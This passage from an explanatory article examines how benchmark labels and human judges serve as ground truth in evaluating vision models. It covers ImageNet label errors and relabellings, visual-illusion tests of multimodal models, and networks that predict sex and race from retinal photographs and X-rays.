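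*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that pixel limits are widely used but calls their relation to human perception "not straightforward". Some researchers now avoid claiming that people cannot see the changes. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and does not describe any of the changes as imperceptible. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats lower scores on LPIPS and a similar measure as evidence of less measured distortion, "not human imperceptibility".

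## Who is wrong when a network and a human label disagree

A rule based on pixel distance copies a picture's label to its near neighbours, so it is only as reliable as that original label. For photographs, the label often comes from the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 pictures used to test networks on 1,000 classes. The people who checked those labels never chose between classes, and several teams have since examined how many of the labels are right.

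### How ImageNet got its labels

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's pictures got their proposed labels. ImageNet's makers took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They entered each class's name and synonyms into several search engines, and also added the name of a broader category, as in "whippet dog". The search term became the proposed label of every picture returned.

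Crowd workers then saw a grid of these pictures with a definition of the class, and ticked the ones that contained an object of that class. They had instructions to ignore anything else in the picture. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), several people checked each picture, and it entered the dataset only if a convincing majority accepted it.

These workers answered yes or no about one class, without knowing what the other 999 were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker checking for one breed would probably accept a picture of a similar breed. The stored label therefore depends heavily on which search returned the picture. It is also a poor stand-in for the human judge in the definition by Huang and colleagues, because that judge ranks all the classes, which these workers never did.

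Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 validation pictures and asked workers the same yes-or-no question about other plausible classes. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted another class at least as often as the stored label. They then showed new workers the most plausible classes side by side and asked which one named the main object. These workers chose the stored label for only about 80% of the pictures.

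Some of these mismatches arise because a picture shows several things. More than a fifth of the pictures contained objects from at least two classes, and in nearly a third of those, most workers chose a main object other than the labelled one. For example, pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier whose uniform is more prominent, and "military uniform" is also a class. Networks still tended to answer "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned how the dataset pairs the two objects, since uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube" but the helmets seldom appear in pictures labelled "military uniform". Scoring against the stored label counts such a network as correct even though most people disagree with it.

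### Earlier relabelings

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, produced a new set of labels called ReaL, for "reassessed labels". Six networks proposed classes for each validation picture, and five people judged whether each proposed class was present, so a picture could keep several labels. Among pictures that kept at least one label, ImageNet's original labels matched the new ones on 90.0%, while the two best networks of the time matched them on 90.5%. By this measure, those networks predicted what people would accept slightly better than the original labels did.

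The networks also appear to have learned which of several correct answers the labelling process tended to record. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Picking one of the correct classes at random would match the stored label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but one of the leading networks matched it 71% of the time.

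*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reviews this and other attempts, two of which covered 20% and 40% of the validation set. It also reports an estimate that about 20% of the validation labels are wrong.

### ReImageNet

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, redid the annotation from scratch. They trained seven annotators, including dog and car enthusiasts but no wildlife experts. The annotators worked through groups of related classes, so that they saw easily confused classes together, and drew a box around each object that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes.

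The labelling rules changed during annotation. At first, annotators were supposed to label every visible object. But they could recognise some tiny objects only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The team switched to labelling objects that stand out at first sight. It also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face, and added tags for imitations and reflections.

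Volkov and colleagues also changed some class definitions. WordNet defines "ear, spike, capitulum" as the spike of a grain plant, but most of the pictures show corn. The team generally preferred to rename a class rather than discard its pictures. This keeps the test usable, but some stored labels count as correct only because the team changed the class's meaning to fit them.

The table shows what the annotators found in the 50,000 pictures.

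| Classes found in the picture | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One, matching the stored label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several, including the stored label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One, different from the stored label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several, not including the stored label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Together, the last three rows show that about 12% of pictures have a wrong label. Several classes appear in 33.3% of the pictures, compared with estimates of 11% to 22% from earlier projects. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their original aim of labelling everything, so the figure depends partly on the instructions.

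In one correction, the annotators changed a snake photograph's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", an American species that evolved to look nearly identical. Non-experts can hardly tell the two apart, so looking harder at the picture would not have helped. The team instead used a reverse image search, which traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. This is good evidence that the snake was a sidewinder, but not proof, since the biologist could have photographed it abroad. A network that answered "sidewinder" would have been marked wrong under the original label, and a crowd of non-experts could not have corrected the mistake.

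Outside evidence is not always available. Another picture shows white cream on a woman's skin. She is wearing a bikini and a sun hat on a beach, so the annotators kept the label "sunscreen". Volkov and colleagues admit that the cream could be body paint and that they can only make an educated guess.

### Accuracy on the corrected labels

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models against both sets of labels, leaving out pictures that showed no ImageNet class. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are language models that also accept pictures, SigLIP 2 learned to match pictures with text, and EVA-02 trained on ImageNet's own labels. The last column covers the 2,763 pictures that show one class other than the stored label.

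| Model | Stored labels | Corrected labels | Corrected labels, one different class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |

Part of the improvement comes from easier scoring, because a model now gets credit for naming any of the classes in a picture. The last column also shows that a wrong label doesn't make the network right, since every model in the table was wrong on more than half of these pictures. The label and the network can both be wrong because there are 1,000 classes, whereas with only two, one of them would have to be right whenever they disagreed.

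EVA-02 gained almost nothing because the old scoring had given it credit for matching wrong labels. It matched the stored label on about 43,940 pictures. On the pictures whose stored label was acceptable, it named a correct class about 42,570 times, so at least 1,370 of its matches were with wrong labels. That is a third of the 4,150 pictures that had a wrong label but showed some ImageNet class. EVA-02 may have learned the mistakes from its training pictures, which ImageNet's makers labelled in the same way, or it may confuse the same lookalikes as people do.

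### When annotators reconsidered

Even the corrected labels contain errors. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier relabelling of 625 classes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was prompted to name the ImageNet classes in the pictures whose stored label the annotators had rejected. On about half of these pictures, its answer was valid but differed from the annotators' labels.

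The annotators then looked at the pictures again. They saw their team's label, the stored label, GPT-4o's answer and SigLIP 2's answer in random order, without knowing which was which. The table shows their decisions in the disputed cases, grouped by how many classes they had originally found.

| Decision | One class | Several classes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or with their own | 52.6% | 49.5% |
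| Kept at least some of their own labels and added nothing from GPT-4o | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Rejected both | 16.5% | 3.0% |

In 50.6% of the single-class cases, the annotators decided that their team's first answer had been completely wrong. These were unusually hard pictures, on which the annotators had rejected the stored label and GPT-4o had then disagreed with the annotators, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole dataset. But even with training and careful instructions, the annotators were not a reliable standard for such pictures. GPT-4o wasn't reliable either, since the annotators still rejected its answer in nearly half the cases.

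### Pictures that every network gets wrong

Researchers often build harder tests by keeping only the pictures that current networks get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, notes that a network also counts as wrong when the label is wrong, so these tests may collect bad labels. Guo ran 103 publicly available classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and used ReImageNet to check the labels. The main group of 66 classifiers, trained on ImageNet labels, all disagreed with the label on the same 1,892 pictures. ReImageNet's annotators had reached a firm decision on 1,833 of these pictures, and 61% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all pictures.

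The 11.1% figure is slightly below ReImageNet's own 12%, probably because Guo excluded the 2% of pictures that the annotators were unsure about.

The mechanism follows from a short formula. Let $\pi$ be the share of all pictures with a wrong label, and $f$ the share of all pictures that every network gets wrong. Let $c$ be the share of the mislabelled pictures that every network gets wrong. Then the share of wrong labels among the pictures that remain is

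$$\theta=\frac{\pi c}{f}.$$

The numerator is the share of all pictures that are mislabelled and remain in the test, and the denominator is the share that remain for any reason. Guo's figures give $\pi=0.111$, $\theta=0.61$ and $f=1{,}833/48{,}912=0.0375$, so

$$c=\frac{\theta f}{\pi}=\frac{0.61\times0.0375}{0.111}\approx0.21.$$

The approximate counts are as follows.

| Stored label | All pictures | Every network wrong | Share |
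|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5,410 | 1,120 | 21% |
| Right | 43,502 | 715 | 1.6% |

A mislabelled picture was therefore more than 12 times as likely to have a label that none of the 66 networks matched. A network can match a correct label by recognising the object, but it can match a wrong label only by giving that particular wrong answer. At least one network did so for 79% of the mislabelled pictures, which again suggests that networks often repeat the dataset's mistakes.

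Another 26% of the pictures had an acceptable label but showed several objects. Only 11% were hard in the way a test builder would want, with a correct label and a single class that none of the 66 networks could name.

Wrong labels also affect the measured errors of a single network. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, disagreed with the label on about a quarter of the pictures, and 28% of those labels were wrong. The share of wrong labels was 18% for the much weaker AlexNet and 42% for the most accurate of the 66 networks. As networks improve, they make fewer mistakes on correctly labelled pictures, so wrong labels account for more of the remaining disagreements.

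Guo fitted a curve to these results. Each time the share of remaining pictures halved, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4. The curve predicted the share of wrong labels well for other networks on the same pictures. In the strictest test on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection made in a similar way, it predicted 46% wrong labels among the pictures that all 66 networks failed, but a separate human relabelling found 67%.

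ImageNet-A is a counterexample. Its makers collected web pictures that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, yet its labels seem no worse than ImageNet's. Guo asked a volunteer to judge the labels of 200 of its pictures without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 140 of the labels and judged 10% of those wrong. The other 60 were unclear, so the share of wrong labels among all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

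One likely reason is that people selected clear pictures of single objects after the networks had failed. Another is that the networks could choose among only 200 classes. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet's own pictures of those classes, 2.3% of the pictures remained, and 24% of those had wrong labels, far below the predicted 60%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% remained and 28% of those had wrong labels. The restriction prevents confusions with the other 800 classes. Those confusions seem to be about equally common whether the label is right or wrong, so the restriction reduces $c$ and $f$ by similar proportions and $\theta$ changes little.

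Correcting a test's labels can also turn answers that were counted as correct into errors. ImageNet-Hard contains pictures that the CLIP network got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. About half come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo rescored the ImageNet pictures that do show an ImageNet class, accepting only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found. The best network's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because about 26% of its former errors became correct but 13% of its former correct answers became errors.

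All these figures depend on which relabelling one trusts. ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the stored label is right for 86% of the pictures. But they would have agreed on about 77% even if each had marked its share of labels wrong at random, because most labels are right according to both.

| | Wrong by ReaL | Right by ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong by ReImageNet | 3,008 | 2,402 |
| Right by ReImageNet | 4,448 | 39,054 |

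Of the 9,858 labels that at least one relabelling rejected, only 31% were rejected by both. Some of the difference may be human label variation, but much of it comes from how the relabelling was done. Guo explains that ReaL rejects more labels mainly because its raters accepted none of the proposed classes for 6% of the pictures, while ReImageNet's annotators labelled any noticeable object. The main result holds under both relabellings. Under ReaL, 69% of the pictures that all 66 networks got wrong had wrong labels, compared with 15.7% of all pictures.

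### Objects that nobody labelled

An object detector has to find every object in a picture, draw a box around it and name its class. If it finds a car that the annotators overlooked, the usual scoring counts its box as an error. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four collections used to test detectors, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes, 9% in Pascal VOC, 40% in COCO and 60% in KITTI. Wrong class names were much rarer than missing boxes, amounting to between 0.1% and 2.6% of the original number of objects.

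Whether a box missing from the original labels is a mistake depends on the purpose of the test. In COCO, the number of missing objects was 44% of the number originally labelled. This fell to 7% when Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class had a probability of at least 0.8 according to the annotators' answers. In KITTI, the new labels include objects in regions of the street scenes that the dataset's makers had deliberately marked as "don't care".

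The new labels reversed the ranking of two programs on KITTI. The researchers scored them by average precision, which rises when a program finds more of the labelled objects with fewer false alarms. RT-DETR, which had trained on KITTI's original labels, fell from 78.5 to 27.3 out of 100. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from written class names, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The researchers suggest that programs like RT-DETR had adapted to the original labels, while some of Grounding DINO's supposed false alarms were real objects. But RT-DETR had learned from labels that left objects out, so its fall partly reflects a change in the task.

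### Scoring answers in words

A language model can answer with any phrase, so someone has to convert that phrase into an ImageNet class before comparing it with a label. Kisel and colleagues compared several ways of doing this:

- Multiple choice. The model picks from four class names, one of which is the stored or corrected label.
- The full list. The model sees all 1,000 class names and has to choose one. An answer that is not on the list counts as wrong.
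- The full list with matching. A program replaces any answer that is not on the list with the class closest in meaning. To do this, it turns each phrase into a list of numbers, designed so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers.
- A free answer with matching. The model sees no list, and the program matches whatever it writes to the closest class.

The table shows accuracy on the same 31,250 pictures, scored against the stored labels.

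| Method | GPT-4o | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 75.4% | 43.4% |
| Full list with matching | 76.4% | 52.7% |
| Free answer with matching | 70.9% | 62.0% |

The best scoring method for one model is the worst or second worst for the other. LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model, gained most from matching because 27% of its answers were not on the list, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. A single published accuracy for such a model is therefore hard to interpret unless the scoring method is also reported.

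A model scores much higher on multiple choice than when it picks from the full list of classes. On a set of 625 pictures, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the three wrong options were random classes and 90.7% when they were classes that EVA-02 often confuses with the stored label. With the full list, it scored 74.7%. It reached 99.6% even though some stored labels were wrong, because the stored label was usually still the best of the four options. When the researchers also offered the corrected label, GPT-4o chose it for only about half of the single-class pictures on which the two labels differed.

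A model's accuracy also depends on how the request is set up. LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.6% on these 625 pictures when it answered with class names but 7.7% when it had to give each class's number. In another test, Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten pictures at a time. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when all ten had the same stored label, because it often gave every picture the same answer.

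Matching can also turn a true answer into an error. Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens" for a picture labelled "lens cap", and ImageNet has no class for lenses. The lens may well have been the most prominent object in the picture, but the answer could count as correct only if the program matched it to "lens cap". Huang and colleagues' definition avoids this problem by assuming that the network and the human judge score the same list of classes.

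### Annotators who see models' suggestions

Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so both large relabelings used models to suggest labels. The suggestions help people notice objects, but they also let the models influence the labels researchers use to test them.

Beyer and colleagues didn't ask people to recheck a picture if all the models had agreed with its stored label, which left 25,111 of the 50,000 pictures unchecked. This shortcut would be fairly safe if the models' mistakes were independent of mistakes in the labels, but most of the models had learned from ImageNet labels. If they had all learned to call a sidewinder a Saharan horned viper, the mistake would have stayed in the new labels, and every network that repeated it would have been marked correct.

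The annotators for ReImageNet saw 20 suggestions per picture from a version of CLIP. In a second round of checks, still under way when Volkov and colleagues published their results, the annotators saw language models' answers instead. They didn't know which model had made a suggestion and could ignore it, but the researchers accept that the suggestions may have influenced them.

Penquitt and colleagues measured this kind of influence by having people label the same objects with and without a proposed class. Seeing the proposal raised the average share of people choosing that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen items in COCO, 7.0 points for Pascal VOC and 4.5 points for animals in COCO. There was no increase for KITTI. People seem to follow a suggestion more readily when the object is hard to identify, which is also when relabelling is most likely to matter.

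This influence probably doesn't explain most of the language models' improvement on corrected labels. Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o gained 6.0 points on their earlier labels, which were made before annotators saw any language model's answers. That gain is somewhat inflated, because they counted every answer as correct on the 4.3% of pictures that showed no ImageNet class. In Guo's study of a sample of ImageNet-Hard, two AI judges picked corrected labels from options that included three models' suggestions. Those three models gained 9.6 points on average from the corrections, only slightly more than the 8.7 gained by other leading models.

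Even when the models' answers are hidden, a person checking a label still sees one suggested answer, the label itself. Guo's volunteer also judged 30 ImageNet pictures on which ReaL and ReImageNet agreed. The volunteer rejected none of the correct labels but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones that they felt able to judge. The sample is tiny, but accepting wrong labels would make a dataset look cleaner than it is. People could instead name the object in their own words without seeing a proposed class, but someone would then have to match their answers to the list of classes, as with a language model's answers.

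## Cases where the fact can be checked without asking people

The Müller-Lyer figure has two lines of equal length, one ending in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads that point inwards. People see the second line as longer, even after measuring both with a ruler.

Suppose a tester shows a network two lines that are the same length but look unequal to people. The network's classes are "top line longer", "bottom line longer" and "same length", and it correctly answers "same length". A human judge who answers by eye picks one of the lines as longer, so the definition by Huang and colleagues counts the network's answer as an error and would pass a network that made the same mistake as the judge.

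The definition works better if the tester asks which line *looks* longer. Measuring the lines cannot answer that question, because the answer depends on how people see them. "Same length" is then a wrong answer, even though the lines are equal.

### Eight ways to ask about an illusion

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested whether two language models that accept pictures can keep these questions apart. He made new drawings of 25 classical illusions of size, shape, brightness, colour, depth and motion, because models have probably seen the famous versions in training. Each illusion came in three versions:

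- The illusion itself.
- A reversed version. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the arrowheads swap places, so the other line should look longer.
- A control without the elements that cause the illusion, such as two lines with no arrowheads.

Four drawings of each version made 300 pictures. Watanabe asked about every picture in eight ways, shown here for the Müller-Lyer figure.

| Wording | What the model reads |
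|---|---|
| False fact | The line that should look shorter is in fact slightly longer. Even so, which looks longer? |
| Neutral | Which line looks longer? |
| Warning | The same question, with advice not to be fooled by appearances |
| Physical fact | Which line is actually longer? |
| Illusion | The same question about looks, with a statement that this is an illusion |
| Kind | The same, with a statement that it is an illusion of length |
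| Name | The same, with the illusion's name |
| Truth | The lines are the same length. Even so, which looks longer? |

Each wording had three paraphrases, and Watanabe put each paraphrase to the model 16 times, which gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers. He did this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without "thinking" (reasoning before the answer), for a total of 460,800 answers. The table shows how often the models gave the illusion answer.

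| Model | Asked for the physical fact | Asked about looks after hearing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no thinking | 13% | 71% |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% |
| Sonnet, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% |

Only the warning reduced the models' illusion answers to questions about how the figure looked; telling them that it was an illusion, or naming the illusion, did not.

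### Separating the picture from the memory of it

These percentages alone do not show that the models responded to the arrowheads. The words "even so" suggest that one line ought to look longer, and a model might simply prefer the word "top". For the 13 illusions with two possible sides, Watanabe therefore set aside the answers that named no side and calculated

$$D=\frac{n_{\text{ill}}}{n_{\text{ill}}+n_{\text{other}}},$$

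where $n_{\text{ill}}$ counts answers that named the side people are supposed to see as longer, larger or lighter, and $n_{\text{other}}$ counts answers that named the other side. He pooled the ordinary and reversed drawings. A model that always says "top" matches the illusion in one version and contradicts it in the other, so its $D$ is 0.5. A value near 1 requires answers that change sides when the arrowheads do.

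Sonnet with thinking had an average $D$ of 0.81 for the neutral question and 0.85 after being told the truth. Haiku with thinking scored 0.79 and 0.77, but without thinking it scored only 0.54 and 0.55, so its many illusion answers mostly did not depend on the drawings. $D$ also varied widely between illusions. Sonnet's was 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer figure but about 0.5 for the Ponzo figure, in which two equal bars lie between converging lines.

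The other 12 illusions call for a yes or a no, such as whether the picture contains a triangle. Watanabe scored these by subtracting the share of illusion answers on the control pictures from the share on the illusions. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When he turned the notches outwards, which should remove the triangle, the models still answered that there was one at least 90% of the time. They also described the control versions of two motion illusions as moving or shimmering, and a figure without any twist as a spiral. In these cases the models seem to have recognised a well-known illusion and given the answer usually associated with it.

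A model can recognise an illusion and also respond to what is in the picture. The "rotating snakes" are stationary rings that people see turning, in a direction that depends on the order of the light and dark patches. All the models usually said that the control version turned too. But on the illusion itself, when Sonnet with thinking named a direction, it was the predicted one 99% of the time, while Haiku named the same direction regardless of the order of the patches.

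By these measures, after being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking was still affected by the drawing itself on 16 of the 25 illusions, and Haiku without thinking on 6. Sonnet's responses to false statements about which side was larger are further evidence of this effect. It usually accepted the false statement on control pictures, but on the illusions its answers mostly contradicted the statement and matched the illusion.

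Watanabe collected no human data. He took the direction of each illusion from earlier research, and some of his drawings may affect people weakly or differently. The study therefore cannot show how closely the models match people on these pictures. He also notes that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, which could produce the same answers as distorted perception would.

### Figures that only resemble illusions

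Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, had already found a way to detect models that answer from memory. He altered ten famous illusions so that appearance and fact agreed. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, one line was much longer than the other. People have no trouble with such pictures, but the three leading models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini) treated most of them as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began with "In the following visual illusion".

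Ullman counted an answer to a real illusion as human-like if it reported what people see or explained that the figure was an illusion. He did not score these answers for accuracy, because he thought the nature of illusions made that impossible. His scoring is a sensible way to study recognition, but it gives the same score to "the red circle is bigger" and "the red circle seems bigger, but they are the same", even though the first is false if the question is about size.

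Models have improved since 2024, but the problem persists. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) describes models that keep giving the familiar answer after someone has introduced a real difference in size. Its remedy is to alter the pictures, give the model special instructions and take a majority vote over five answers. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 got 90.48% of 630 test pictures right.

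The same habit could have helped the models in Watanabe's test. In his figures comparing lengths, sizes or shades, "same" was the physically correct answer whenever the misleading elements were present. A model could answer correctly by recognising the figure and recalling that the lines are equal. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in control pictures, where the models detected them 77% to 100% of the time. A stricter test would put a real difference into a figure that still had its arrowheads.

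### Colours, pixels and uniforms

Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, avoided famous illusions by making 19,000 realistic pictures, half with illusions built in and half as controls. They recruited 241 people to judge the pictures. Five people judged each one, and the researchers counted it as an illusion only if it deceived most of them.

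Every question came in two forms, one about pixel values and one about human perception, each with its own answer key. In a typical picture, two patches of wall have identical pixels, but one looks darker because its surroundings are brighter. "The same" is the correct answer only to the question about pixels.

At first, LLaVA-1.5, an openly available model, gave the pixel answer on illusions of this type about as often when asked about perception (32% of the time) as when asked about pixels (35%). After training on both kinds of question, it gave the pixel answer to 84% of the pixel questions and the human answer to 79% of the perception questions. One network can therefore learn both standards, as long as the question makes clear which one applies.

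Mao and colleagues also trained plain image classifiers to identify the darker of two rectangles. The classifiers were right more than 95% of the time on ordinary pictures but did worse on illusions. They learn no language, so they had no descriptions of illusions to memorize. Some illusions therefore seem to arise from how networks process pictures and not only from what they memorize.

Another group of pictures shows that people can experience an illusion and still be right about the object pictured. The researchers took photographs dominated by one colour, such as red, and applied a filter that left no red pixels. People still called an athlete's uniform red, although its pixels were green. They were presumably right about the uniform itself, because human vision corrects for the colour of the light.

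Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions in Humans and AI*, give a medical example. People see exaggerated contrast where a light area meets a dark one, an effect called Mach bands. This distorts how bright parts of an X-ray look, but it helps radiologists notice faint lesions. A network that reported the exact brightness would describe the image more accurately but could still be worse at finding disease.

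Which answer is the error depends on the question. "What colour is this?" can be about the pixel values, the colour a person sees, or the actual colour of the cloth. Huang and colleagues assume in their definition that the question is already settled, but a human judge is the proper standard only when the question is about appearance.

### Sex in retinal photographs

Besides misperceiving illusions, people miss some facts entirely. Eye doctors had no known way to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 patients. In both groups, the networks predicted recorded sex with an AUC of 0.97.

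AUC, also written AUROC, measures how well scores separate two groups. Here it is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

Later studies confirm that the signal exists, but it is weaker in some patients. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021), a network reached an AUC of only 0.80 with 135,667 images from a mixed clinical population. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021), a network identified sex correctly in 86.5% of images from a mostly healthy group and 78.6% of images from a specialist eye hospital. At the hospital, it was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea (the centre of sharp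 vision) and 69.4% of eyes with a diseased one.

One picture in the study by Korot and colleagues came from a person whose genetic sex differed from their recorded sex. The network's answer matched the genetic sex, so the researchers counted it as an error. The match could easily be luck, since the network got about one picture in seven wrong. But the case shows that even a medical record is not the final authority on a person's chromosomes.

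Using doctors as the human judge would make this network's error rate look far higher than it is. If the doctors guess at random, they disagree with the network on half of the pictures, so its measured error rate is 50% instead of the true 13.5%.

Doctors can learn to see some of what the network detects. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked for the features behind a network's answers and taught them to 26 ophthalmologists. The doctors performed no better than chance before the training and far better afterwards. If their judgment were the standard, some of the network's answers would have counted as errors before the training but not after it, although neither the network nor the eyes being examined had changed.

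Other researchers have found part of the signal by measuring the photographs directly. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) reports an earlier result in which known features, such as the paths of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, distinguished young men from young women with an AUC of about 0.78. Women's discs were more oval, for example. These differences make it less likely that the networks depend only on a quirk of the cameras.

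### Recorded race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from a medical scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The table compares these predictions with predictions from other information.

| Basis of the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
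| X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| CT scans of the chest | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases | up to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | up to 0.65 |

None of the obvious explanations predicts race nearly as well as the scans do. When the researchers filtered out the broad shapes, they could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays, but networks trained on the filtered pictures still predicted race well. Networks also predicted race better than chance from pictures of only 4 by 4 pixels.

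Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and they checked the networks against patients' own reports. Race in this sense differs from the length of a line because no measurement of the body could overrule a patient's report. The network predicts what a patient would say about their race, which the radiologist cannot see.

Networks may predict race partly from how hospitals take the pictures. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite work by Burns and colleagues, who predicted race from the mix of grey levels alone, without any anatomy. They also cite Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), which found that technical settings, such as the view position, contribute a lot. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of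 demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that predictions of age and sex carried over to other hospitals but predictions of race did not. The race predictions seem to have relied on other characteristics that differ between groups.

However, Gichoya and colleagues still got good predictions when they trained networks on X-rays from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. They could not find any feature that explained the result.

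A correct prediction can also be a poor guide to what a picture contains. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) recounts how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans from X-rays of their knees. A knee X-ray doesn't show whether a patient avoids beans, so the network must have used something associated with avoiding them, perhaps where the patient lived.

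### When the signal influences a diagnosis

These networks can be read as perceiving more than people do, which is plainly right when they predict sex and a record confirms the answer. This ability may also have medical uses. Poplin and colleagues predicted major heart problems from the same kind of photographs with an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, used networks to examine whether an eye disease caused by diabetes looks different in men and women. If it does, a network that detects sex could diagnose the disease better.

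On the other reading, the network uses a signal that should not affect its decision. A patient's race could shift a network's answer about pneumonia, and a radiologist who cannot see race in the scan would not notice. Gichoya and colleagues therefore regard their finding as an enormous risk.

A diagnostic network's ability to detect race does not prove that it uses race to diagnose. Sutariya and Petersen cite studies by Glocker and colleagues in which networks trained for diagnosis carried about as much information on race as a network trained on ordinary photographs. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), however, recovered race from the internal features of three current medical networks with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.78, and sex with AUCs of 0.89 to 1.00.

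Evidence of harm comes from comparing groups of patients. According to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024), the networks that best predicted demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups, though this is only a correlation. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports that none of 299 chest X-ray models had a significant difference in AUC between races. However, the rate at which they wrongly flagged healthy patients differed between races for 259 of the models in one hospital dataset and 140 in another.

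A small example shows how both results can hold. In group A, two healthy patients score 0.2 and 0.4 for a disease, and two ill patients score 0.6 and 0.8. In group B, every score is 0.15 higher. Within each group, every ill patient scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUC is 1 in both. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags no healthy patient in group A and wrongly flags one in group B, whose score is 0.55.

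Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap*, tested whether diagnoses depend on age and sex by removing the parts of a network's features that indicate them and retraining a simple disease classifier on the rest. AUC fell in all 12 combinations of network and disease task. The classifier may have been using a shortcut, treating older-looking eyes as diseased. But AUC could also fall because the disease resembles ageing, so that removing age also removes real signs of disease. Glaucoma, for example, changes the optic disc much as age does.

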